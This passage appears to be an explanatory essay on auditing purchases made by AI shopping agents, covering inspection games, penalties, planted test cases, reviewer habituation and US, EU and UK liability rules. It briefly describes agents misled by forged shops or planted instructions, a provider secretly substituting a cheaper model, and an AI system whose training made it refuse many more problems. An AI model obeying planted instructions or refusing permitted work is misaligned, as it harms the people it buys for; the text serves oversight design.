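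The form of the penalty also matters. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two real examples. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100, while China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. The next table compares a fixed penalty with a proportional one.

| Purchase amount | Check rate needed if F is $200 | Check rate needed if F is five times the amount |
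|---|---|---|
| $20 | 14% | 26% |
| $49 | 32% | 27% |
| $100 | 55% | 28% |
| $200 | 83% | 28% |
| $1,000 | none | 28% |

With a fixed $200 penalty, no check rate deters manipulation above about $300. A principal who can impose only small penalties should therefore use random checks for small purchases and protect large ones in other ways.

Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. Checking 32% of $49 purchases costs about 70 cents per purchase, including the good deals lost. If 1% of these purchases would be manipulated without checks, not checking costs only 39 cents per purchase. Checks save money if that rate would exceed about 1.8%, or if F is above roughly $400. However, the running example's 1% is an average over all amounts. If a $50 threshold leads manipulators to move down from higher prices, the rate just below it could easily be above 1.8%.

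### When neither side can be predictable

So far the principal has announced a check rate and kept to it. Suppose instead that the principal decides each day whether checking is worthwhile, and F is $200. If the principal never checks, manipulators always try, so the principal should check everything. Manipulators then stop trying, the checks become a waste of money, and the principal gives them up.

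Economists call this an inspection game. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares it to a penalty kick in soccer, where a goalkeeper who always dives left will soon see every kick go right. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

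Manipulators are indifferent when the check rate is the 32% calculated above. The principal is indifferent when a check saves exactly what it costs:

p·d·loss = c

p = c / (d·loss)

On a $49 purchase with an unrecovered share of 80%, the loss is $39.20. With a $2 review, p is 2 / (0.60 × 39.20), or about 8.5%. Including lost deals would raise p to 9.3%. This outcome requires enough potential manipulators to push the rate that high. If there are fewer, the principal never checks and all of them get through.

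The penalty F does not appear in the formula for p. Raising F makes manipulation less attractive, so the principal can check less often, until manipulators are again indifferent. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) presents this as its main result and recommends changing what the police gain from enforcement rather than the penalty. The next table applies both ideas to the $49 purchase.

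| Change | Share of purchases manipulated | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| None (F = $200, c = $2) | 8.5% | 32% |
| F rises to $400 | 8.5% | 18% |
| c falls to $1 | 4.3% | 32% |
| The principal collects the $200 penalty | 1.4% | 32% |

The last row shows that Tsebelis's result depends on who receives the penalty. If the principal collects it, each successful check earns $200 in addition to preventing a loss, so checking is worthwhile at a much lower manipulation rate. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a related objection to Tsebelis, that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion.

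Paying bonuses to honest sellers could encourage cheating, because it makes each check of an honest seller more expensive. Standard theory predicts this effect for similar reasons, but *Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports an experiment in which fines deterred cheating and bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted.

People don't play the inspection game exactly as theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play it for 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, and half could pay for inspections. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was either 6 or 25. In theory, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft also fell. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter because people are less strategic than the theory assumes.

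Rauhut (2009) adds in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in these situations. Software that tries thousands of prices could learn much faster, so the theory may describe automated manipulators better than it describes people in a laboratory.

### Committing to checks that find nothing

A principal can greatly reduce its costs by committing to a check rate. At 8.5% manipulation, the average loss is $3.33 per purchase, and checking doesn't reduce the total cost because each check costs as much as it saves. If the principal instead commits to checking just over 32% of purchases, manipulation stops and reviews cost an average of about 64 cents per purchase.

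But those reviews will look wasteful. A firm that makes 1,000 such purchases a month would pay about $640 for 321 checks and find nothing. A manager looking for savings would probably cut them, and manipulation would return once sellers noticed. The same is true of tax audits, according to Caltech. Auditing an honest low-income taxpayer brings in no money, but without these audits people with high incomes would start reporting low ones.

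One way to commit is to let software choose which purchases to check, at a rate that managers can't change from day to day. The firm should publish the rate, since manipulators can respond only to a risk they know about. But it should keep secret which purchases it will check until the agent has committed to a seller and a price.

Another way is to have someone else set the audit policy. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government that can't commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can if it delegates the policy to a manager under a simple incentive scheme based on public totals.

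The incentive scheme needs care, however. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyzes an authority that sees how many offenders its monitor detects, but not how hard the monitor looks. Suppose a reviewing company reports 60 catches among 10,000 purchases. It may have checked half of them when 2% were manipulated, or a tenth of them when 10% were. If both lead to the same report and pay, the company will check fewer purchases because that is cheaper. The paper finds that this can lead to too little enforcement, and that heavier penalties can reduce deterrence.

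Paying reviewers per catch also has a flaw, since those who deter every manipulator would earn nothing. It would be better to pay them for completed checks and for catching fake manipulations that the firm plants among the real purchases.

The committed rate should also include a safety margin. Das and colleagues assume that when people are indifferent between honesty and lying, they do whatever is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, a false claim gains 1 unit and costs 4 if audited, so the critical audit rate is 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the principal's average payoff is nearly 1.9 units, but at exactly 25% it could be as low as 0.25. For the $49 purchase, if the catch rate is 50% rather than 60%, the required check rate is 39%, and a principal who checks only 32% deters nobody. Raising the check rate from 32% to 39% costs about 13 cents per purchase.

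Having too few reviewers can be just as bad. If the firm can check only 200 of its 1,000 purchases and spreads the checks evenly, a manipulator still earns an average of about $18 per attempt.

Das and colleagues also prove that heavier penalties can only help a principal who commits to an audit rate, because the principal can lower that rate in proportion and keep people just as honest for less money. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis, whose police adjust enforcement to the amount of crime. A principal who can't commit should therefore invest in cheaper checks before seeking heavier penalties.

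### Contracts with AI providers and rewards for AI auditors

An agent's provider may also have a reason to cheat. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that could secretly use a cheaper model than the customer expects. The customer sees a cheap signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

In a test on question-answering data, the best contract had the customer inspect only short answers and pay 47 cents for those that people preferred to a reference answer. The customer paid 3 cents for long answers without inspecting them. The customer gained 14% more than under the best contract that did not let them choose when to inspect.

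With random inspection in this setting, the customer can always inspect half as often and double the reward for passing, which saves money without weakening the incentive. So no contract is the best one, and the better ones involve enormous payments that almost nobody receives. The deterrence formula similarly allows fewer checks as the penalty rises. A penalty of about $8,000 would let the principal check just 1% of the $49 purchases, and a penalty of about $80,000 would reduce that to 0.1%.

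Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists under either of two realistic restrictions. Either the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, or an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. Under either restriction, random inspection is never worse than a fixed rule and is sometimes better. In commerce, a natural limit is that a seller can't lose more than it has at stake.

When an AI does the checking, training rewards replace wages. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check them. Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching an error, loses 1 point for each audit and loses 2 more for a false alarm. Auditing then breaks even at an error rate of 25%. As in the inspection game, penalizing the solver more heavily reduces auditing but leaves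 that error rate unchanged.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept changing the rewards during training. They used two copies of a small coding model, one to write programs and one to write tests to expose mistakes. Wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On 400 problems from a different collection, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% under one of the fixed schemes.

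But the system also declined to answer many more of those problems, and it did worse on them than the original model by the researchers' own measure of overall value. A shopping system trained this way might avoid bad purchases partly by refusing good ones. The study ran each training method only once, so it is early evidence that adaptive rewards can keep an AI auditor useful.

### Whom a penalty can reach

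These models assume that the cheater has something to lose. An agent deceived by a forged page gains nothing from the fraud and does not weigh a penalty when it pays. Penalties in training may make a later version of the agent more careful, but they don't deter the forger. For a purchase, the penalty F must therefore fall on the outside manipulator, who may be anonymous.

A wallet or marketplace can still create a penalty by requiring sellers to put something at risk. The figures below are illustrative and apply to a $49 manipulation.

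| What a caught seller loses | F | Check rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | none |
| A web shop that costs $20 to replace | $20 | none |
| A deposit | $200 | 32% |
| An established business with $5,000 of future profit | $5,000 | 1.6% |

Excluding a dishonest merchant hurts an established business much more than a forger who can reopen under another name. The penalty is never more than the cost of a new identity, so verifying sellers' identities makes every check a stronger deterrent. A marketplace that does this could check perhaps 2% of purchases from sellers with a long record and ask new sellers for a deposit.

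A deposit has to grow with the number of sales. At a 32% check rate, a single $200 deposit is barely enough to deter one fake sale. A forger who can make ten sales before anyone acts, and who loses the deposit only once, makes an average profit of about $209.

Delayed payouts help deter manipulators. Suppose the wallet holds a seller's money until it finishes its checks, and cancels every pending payout if it finds one fraud. An honest business tempted to cheat once then risks losing all its pending payouts. An entirely fake shop has no honest earnings to lose, but each extra sale raises the chance of losing the money from the others. At a 32% check rate, the fake shop's average profit peaks at about $79 after four sales. If opening a new shop costs more than that, the delay deters the forger without any deposit. With a $200 deposit as well, a forger who makes more than one fake sale loses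 money on average.

Delay also gives buyers time to complain that nothing arrived, which could raise the catch rate for theft well above 60%. It does little against steering, because the goods do arrive.

These penalties can also fall on honest sellers. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good purchases and each rejection forfeits a $200 deposit, an honest seller loses an average of about $1.29 per $49 sale at a 32% check rate. A wallet should therefore refuse suspicious purchases but keep the deposit only when it can prove manipulation. If it can prove only half of the cases it catches, the average penalty falls to $100 and the check rate needed rises to 54%. It must also establish who was responsible, since someone other than the shop may have planted the instructions that misled the agent, possibly to get a rival excluded.

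Steering is hard to deter mainly because it is hard to prove. Suppose an established seller gains $5 from a misleading claim that costs almost nothing to write, and reviewers catch 15% of the misleading claims they check. If every seller caught lost a business worth $5,000, checking 0.7% of purchases would be enough to deter the claim. But few marketplaces would expel a merchant for one persuasive sentence. If only 1% of the sellers caught were expelled, the average penalty would be $50, and the marketplace would have to check about 61% of purchases.

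## Testing the threshold and adjusting it

The running example's threshold of $2,270 depends on seven estimates, and some of them are little better than guesses when an agent starts work. A principal can improve them while the agent is buying things:

1. Record every request, including its amount, its risk score, when the reviewer opened it, the decision and how the purchase turned out.
2. Audit a random sample of the purchases that went through without review.
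3. Plant harmless fake manipulations among the requests to measure the catch rate.
4. Re-estimate each quantity, separately for each kind of purchase where there is enough data.
5. Recompute the threshold.
6. Move toward the new threshold in small steps, and decide beforehand what result would restore the old one.

Outcomes take time to become known. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that Stripe excluded the latest 60 days of payments from its fraud model's training data because cardholders can take weeks to notice and dispute a bad charge.

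### What the records leave out

Even complete records can mislead, because they don't show whether a refused purchase would have been good. Theft in an unreviewed purchase is usually discovered when nothing arrives, but steering rarely is. Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test further, they can misjudge how accurate the first test was.

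Suppose a firm makes 10,000 purchases, reviews the 1,000 riskiest and finds that 30 were manipulated. Counting only those 30 gives a manipulation rate of 0.3%, low enough to abandon review in the running example. The firm then audits 300 of the other 9,000 at random and finds three more. Each audited purchase represents 30 of the 9,000, so the firm should expect about 90 manipulated purchases among those it never reviewed. The overall rate is then about 1.2%, four times the first estimate. With only three cases in the sample, the true number among the 9,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 260.

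The audit sample can favor riskier purchases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compares two ways for an insurer to choose which claims to investigate. In its simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted risk could leave the insurer with a permanently wrong model of fraud. Choosing at random, with riskier claims more likely to be picked, appeared to correct the model over time. A principal can do the same by giving every purchase some chance of an audit and counting each audited purchase as one divided by that chance. It's best not to make that chance too small, because a single bad purchase with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an audit would count as 1,000 bad purchases.

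Testing the threshold also requires a sample of refused purchases. Manapat's simplest method lets through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked. In his invented example, the model would block 100,000 payments out of a million. Of the 5,000 that go through, 4,000 are fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among all 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score too low to block, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Manapat prefers to release more payments near the cutoff, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores.

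In the running example, about 23% of the purchases a reviewer refuses are manipulated, so completing a refused $200 purchase to see what arrives loses about $22 on average. A ten-minute investigation of the seller would cost $6 at the earlier wage and risk nothing. For purchases below about $55, completing the purchase is cheaper than investigating, although it will not reveal steering.

### How many purchases to audit

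Suppose a principal audits n purchases and finds no manipulation. If the audits are perfect and the purchases independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest manipulation rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

So 300 clean audits mean that p is probably below 1%. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked. The same question matters here. If an audit catches only a share d of manipulated purchases, the bound becomes

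p ≈ 3 / (n·d)

At a 60% catch rate, it takes 500 clean audits to show that p is below 1%. At 15%, the earlier figure for hidden steering, it takes 2,000. Audits don't hold up purchases, so auditors can spend longer on each one than reviewers can and should catch more.

Audits that find only a few manipulated purchases leave p uncertain. If 300 perfect audits find three manipulated purchases, the best estimate of p is 1%, but anything from about 0.2% to 2.9% is plausible. With the other figures from the running example, the threshold calculation gives no review at the low end of that range and review of every purchase above about $200 at the high end.

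### Planting test cases

A planted case measures the catch rate directly because the principal already knows the right answer. It must look like an ordinary request and contain something a careful reviewer could find. For example, in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, twelve experts reviewed the AI's scores, 26 of which were planted errors. Each planted score differed from the AI's original by at least two points, and the researchers kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

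When a test involves a purchase, software should cancel it before any money moves, even if the reviewer approves it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend this safeguard in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks could document what their agents do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also suggest replaying real near misses. Unlike planted tests, these have no answer set in advance, so someone first has to work out the right one without time pressure. The principal can then see how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload.

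In the running example, review costs more than it saves if the catch rate is below 49%. If reviewers catch 60% of planted cases, the principal needs about 80 planted cases to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 49%. A firm with 1,000 reviews a month that plants one test per hundred would need eight months. Planting many more would be quicker, but reviewers might start expecting bad purchases and look harder than usual. The tests should include forged shops, steering and obvious overspending, with a separate catch rate for each, because an average that includes the easy cases would be misleading.

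### Evidence that approval is real

Hsu and colleagues would accept that people approve an agent's actions only if the logs show it, because an approval setting proves little by itself. They look for reviewers who take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. They also want screens that name exactly what each action will affect, someone to check a sample of the decisions, and planted errors to test the reviewers. If the logs show that reviewers accept requests reflexively, they would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply.

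Response times can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their comments per review fell by 22%. But the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. The code probably spent the extra time waiting in a queue, so an approval log should record both when each request arrived and when the reviewer opened it.

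Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, partly because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. But they had no direct measure of the agents' quality, and better code would also deserve more approvals. Planted errors could help distinguish these explanations, since reviewers should catch them at the same rate if only the agents have changed. The wording of comments is less useful because there is little to analyze. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the median comment was 11 words long.

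Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many reviews each person handles in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. To enforce these limits, a firm would track how long requests have been waiting, how many are approved per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they escalate or override, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds a limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers. For purchases, slowing the agents down is the worst of these options if offers expire during the delay.

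### How review quality limits what a threshold can achieve

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a confidence threshold were flagged for human review. No clinician reviewed the flagged answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a person would resolve 90% of them, and then varied that rate.

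| Assumed success of human review | Average share of cases sent to a person | Highest reliability target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53% | at least 85% |
| 95% | 45% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 39% | at least 85% |

The study tested no target above 85%. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, no threshold could have taken the combined system above 90%, because the answers accepted without review were less reliable than the reviewer. Raising the confidence an answer needs to skip review would only send more cases to that reviewer.

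Purchases have a similar limit. If p is 1% and reviewers catch 60%, reviewing every purchase still leaves about 0.4% of them manipulated. A firm that wants no more than 0.2% needs reviewers who catch at least 80%, or an agent that is harder to deceive.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the minimum share of cases that human reviewers must resolve for each system to meet a 76% target. That share was 68% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A principal with little evidence about its reviewers should prefer a system that can meet the target with weaker review.

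### Which estimate to improve first

In the running example, p, d and r multiply one another, so a 20% error in any of them has almost the same effect. If the true value of one is 20% lower than the estimate, no purchase is worth reviewing. If it is 20% higher, the break-even amount falls from $2,270 to about $1,080. A 20% error in the review cost moves the break-even amount only to about $1,820 or $2,730.

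Some quantities are much more uncertain than others, though. The next table shows how much review of a $5,000 purchase is worth as each quantity varies across a plausible range while the others stay fixed. In the base case, review is worth $2.40.

| Quantity | Range | Value of review at the low end | Value of review at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation rate (p) | 0.1% to 3% | −$19 | $51 |
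| Catch rate (d) | 14% to 89% | −$16 | $14 |
| Unrecovered share (r) | 38% to 85% | −$10 | $4 |
| Margin (m) | 5% to 20% | $12 | −$17 |
| Deal-loss rate (q) | 1% to 10% | $7 | −$36 |
| Wrong-rejection rate (f) | 1% to 10% | $7 | −$36 |
| Review cost (c) | $1 to $4 | $3.40 | $0.40 |

The manipulation rate p is the most worth measuring, because the value of review varies by $70 across its range. It is also among the hardest to measure, so a principal might begin with the deal-loss rate q, which can be measured with little more than timestamps. If q is 10%, review loses money at any p below about 2.4%, and the principal should fix the delay before paying for hundreds of audits. Measuring reviewers' time to the second is hardly worth the effort.

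### Changing the threshold in small steps

A threshold chosen to fit past data usually performs better on that data than it does later. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on half of their cases and tested it on the other half. When they aimed five percentage points above the target, 95% of the thresholds passed the test. Without that margin, only 46% did.

Past payments can also show roughly what a new rule would do. Before a merchant adds or changes a fraud rule, Stripe finds the earlier payments that match it and summarizes their number, value and disputes. But a preview can't show how sellers will respond. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker whose published rule changes how people behave, and who sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Samples from before a change may therefore be of little use for estimating p afterwards.

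If the principal raises the spending cap from $200 to $250, the new audits should concentrate on purchases between those amounts, which people used to review. With the running example's other figures, skipping review of these purchases is right if p is below about 2.7%. The principal could decide in advance to restore the $200 cap if the first 100 audits find two or more manipulated purchases. If the audits are accurate, this rule would restore the old cap about 80% of the time when p is 3%, and 26% of the time when p is 1%. Restoring the old cap unnecessarily would cost less than $2 per purchase in extra review.

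Someone also needs the authority to act on a bad result. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to pause an agent, revoke its access to tools and undo actions that haven't yet taken effect.

### Warning signs between audits

Some problems show up in the logs before the next audit.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals close to 100% | Reviewers click through without reading | Whether they catch planted cases |
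| A growing queue | The threshold sends too many requests for the available reviewers | Arrivals per hour and lapsed offers |
| Purchases bunched just under the cap | Sellers have learned the cap, or the agent is splitting orders | Prices before the cap existed, and repeat orders from one seller |
| A catch rate that falls through the day | Tired reviewers | Planted cases at random times, compared for the same reviewer |
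| Planted cases caught while losses rise | The tests are too easy, or losses come from unreviewed purchases | Recent losses that resemble none of the tests |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Yu and colleagues suggest a second check when one reviewer approves a long run of requests, but a reviewer who performs as in the running example has a 7% chance of approving any given 100 requests in a row. Many ordinary prices are $49 or $99, so some bunching below a round-number cap is normal. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% in the morning to 40% in the afternoon takes about 100 planted cases in each period, more than most firms will have for one reviewer.

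### When a new model resets the threshold

A new agent model can suddenly change p and m. Hsu and colleagues would normally void earlier evidence about an agent if its model or surrounding software changed in a way that could alter the behavior they tested, if it gained more consequential powers, or if it lost an important safeguard. A principal should then return to the threshold it would use for an untested agent.

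Smaller changes need less work. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by what they affect, and their distinctions carry over to purchases:

- If reviewers' wages rise, the principal only has to recompute the threshold.
- If the principal decides to count steering as manipulation, it can reassess old purchases, provided the records show what the agent saw.
- If the model, its tools or the shops it uses change materially, the principal has to test the agent again.

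Estimates of r and c should mostly carry over to a new model, and so should the estimate of q if requests arrive at the same rate. The catch rate needs a shorter retest, because the new model may write more persuasive requests.

Replaying old purchases can speed up the rest of a new model's testing. The principal could give the old and new models the same 1,000 shopping tasks, using saved pages and no real payments, and audit only the tasks where their choices differ. Because saved pages contain no new tricks, the new model still needs random audits of live purchases before the principal raises its cap. Providers may also update a model without changing its name. A principal who can't fix the version should repeat a small set of these tasks every week and treat the model as new if the number of differences jumps without explanation.

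## How liability and competition move the threshold

In the running example, the principal sets the threshold, pays for every review and bears every loss that refunds don't cover. In practice, a wallet, a bank or the company behind the agent often sets the threshold, and much of the loss may fall on someone else.

### Thresholds set by someone who bears part of the loss

Let s be the share of the loss that falls on whoever sets the threshold. If they still pay the full cost of review, the cut-off becomes

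p* = (c/V + m·k) / (s·d·r + m·k)

For a $2,000 purchase, the threshold p* is about 1.0% if the party deciding on review bears the whole loss and about 2.0% if it bears half. A party that bears half therefore leaves purchases with manipulation rates between those two figures unreviewed, although review would be worth more than it costs. At a manipulation rate of 1.5%, for instance, reviewing the purchase gains $4.60 overall but leaves that party $2.60 worse off.

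The burden of review can also fall on other people. Suppose a wallet provider earns a 1% fee on good purchases and its customers review purchases in their own time. The provider loses only its fee when a good deal lapses.

| Who sets the threshold | Share of loss borne | Cost of the reviewer's time | Cost of losing a good deal | Review if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | All | $2 | 10% of the amount | 1.0% |
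| Principal | Half | $2 | 10% of the amount | 2.0% |
| Wallet | All | Nothing | 1% of the amount | 0.08% |
| Wallet | None | Nothing | 1% of the amount | never |

A wallet provider that bears no losses has no direct financial reason to ask for approval, though it may worry about its reputation. A provider that bears all losses asks too often, because it ignores its customers' time and the bargains they miss. Even if p were 0.1%, it would send the $2,000 purchase for approval, at an overall loss of about $9.

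Refunds also make the principal's interest differ from everyone else's, because a bank or merchant pays for them. In the figures given earlier, European customers bore about 38% of card fraud losses. If r is 38%, a principal would review a $2,000 card purchase when p is above 2.1%. If we count the whole payment as a loss, no matter who bears it, the cut-off falls to 0.8%. But merchants also lose money when a good sale falls through, and if that costs them 5% of the price, the cut-off rises to about 1.1%.

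### What counts as authorized in the United States

US law limits what consumers can lose on unauthorized payments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* gives the usual limits as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer notifies the bank properly. Many card issuers waive even these amounts. The limits make a large difference to how carefully a principal should review a $2,000 purchase:

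| Most the principal can lose | Review if p is above |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.8% |
| $500 | 3.2% |
| $50 | 26% |
| Nothing | never |

However, this protection may not cover a purchase by the principal's own agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide from another law firm, Goodwin, explains the rules for each kind of payment.

For debit cards and transfers from consumer accounts, Regulation E presumes that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to make it. This holds even if the agent did something the consumer never intended, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions. The CBA, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the usual limits on consumer liability may not apply to agents.

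Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is unauthorized only if whoever made it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is the authority an agent reasonably seems to others to have, so it arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The customer can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

State law governs commercial payments and wire transfers. If a firm and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is generally liable for a payment even if nobody authorized it. A firm whose agent pays by wire therefore has more reason to review purchases than a household paying by credit card.

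When a cardholder wins a dispute, the issuer normally credits the cardholder first. It can then recover the money from the merchant's bank, and ultimately from the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorized the purchase and proved their identity. If the purchase passed a 3DS check, the issuer generally bears the fraud loss under card-network rules. This does not apply to complaints about the goods, so a merchant can authenticate the buyer correctly and still lose a dispute over what the agent bought.

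According to Goodwin's summary, Visa's rules require a company that offers agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the limits in that instruction and keep records. Following the rules probably protects the company from network penalties, but not from a claim by its own customer.

US law is least settled on that claim. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the traveler one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts have not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI, so the outcome would depend heavily on what the traveler asked for and what the records show.

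Goodwin describes the same tradeoff that underlies the break-even rule. A provider could require users to approve the merchant's terms before each purchase, which would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive. Goodwin's compromise is to require confirmation for unusual merchants, unusual amounts and new payment methods.

### Banks put the loss on customers

Several large US banks have tried to settle liability for AI agents' transactions in their customer terms. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. The agreement deems such transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). Customers are liable even when the agent misreads an instruction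 or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

Citi went further, with new terms that make customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. If such terms hold up, r for a manipulated bank transfer could approach 100%, and customers would have good reason to set a low threshold. These terms concern agents with access to a bank account. An agent that pays with a one-time card number from a wallet falls mainly under the card rules.

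Other banks have kept agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi do not let outside agents operate in customers' accounts. Bank of America restricts them while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, which is in effect a review threshold of zero.

Part of the reason may be that the banks would lose deposits if agents moved idle cash to higher-paying accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half of the banks' combined earnings. A bank's threshold could therefore be stricter than its customers want, even if the bank is right about fraud.

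On 22 September 2026, six banks jointly warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). The banks included NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One and New Zealand's ASB, according to *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (金融界, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters article. They argued that the technology was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protection, and that consumers did not know whom to ask for help when something went wrong.

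The banks were concerned that an agent might steer its user toward a payment method with weaker protection. With the European loss shares used earlier, paying for the same $2,000 purchase by credit transfer instead of card would raise the principal's average loss from $7.60 to $17 at a 1% manipulation rate. An approval screen should therefore show how the agent intends to pay. The banks also want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, which would help measure how often such transactions go wrong.

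The banks' terms may not last. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the question to reach the courts.

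### European and British rules

Under the EU's current payments directive, PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorized, and a record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. Customers can be liable for up to €50 if their card was lost or stolen, and for the full amount if they were grossly negligent. If the bank did not require strong authentication, they are liable for nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

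The directive does not settle whether a customer who signs an open mandate has consented to every purchase an agent later makes under it. An existing refund rule might help when a merchant starts a payment and the customer did not know the exact amount in advance. The customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. This could cover an unexpectedly high hotel bill, but probably not fake shoes bought for $99 under a $100 limit.

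Consumers in the EU and the UK can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This makes r much lower for many steered purchases, because the principal can return the overpriced headphones. The right to cancel does not help against a fake shop, and it does not cover some purchases, such as flights and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

The UK kept most of the PSD2 rules, with a £35 limit instead of €50. For credit card purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000, the card issuer shares the merchant's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract, although a wallet between the card and the merchant can remove the issuer's liability. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. It is unclear whether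 this applies when a fraudster tricks the customer's agent without ever communicating with the customer.

Splitting the cost of fraud between two banks gives both a reason to look for it, but each bears only half the loss, as in the $2,000 example. A customer who will be reimbursed has little financial reason to review at all. British banks may deduct up to £100 from many claims and refuse to reimburse grossly negligent customers, so that customers keep some incentive to review.

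The EU is finalizing a payments regulation that negotiators agreed on in November 2025. It would require online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it to compensate banks that had refunded the victims. This would put some of the cost of fraud on companies that can remove a fake shop for everyone at once.

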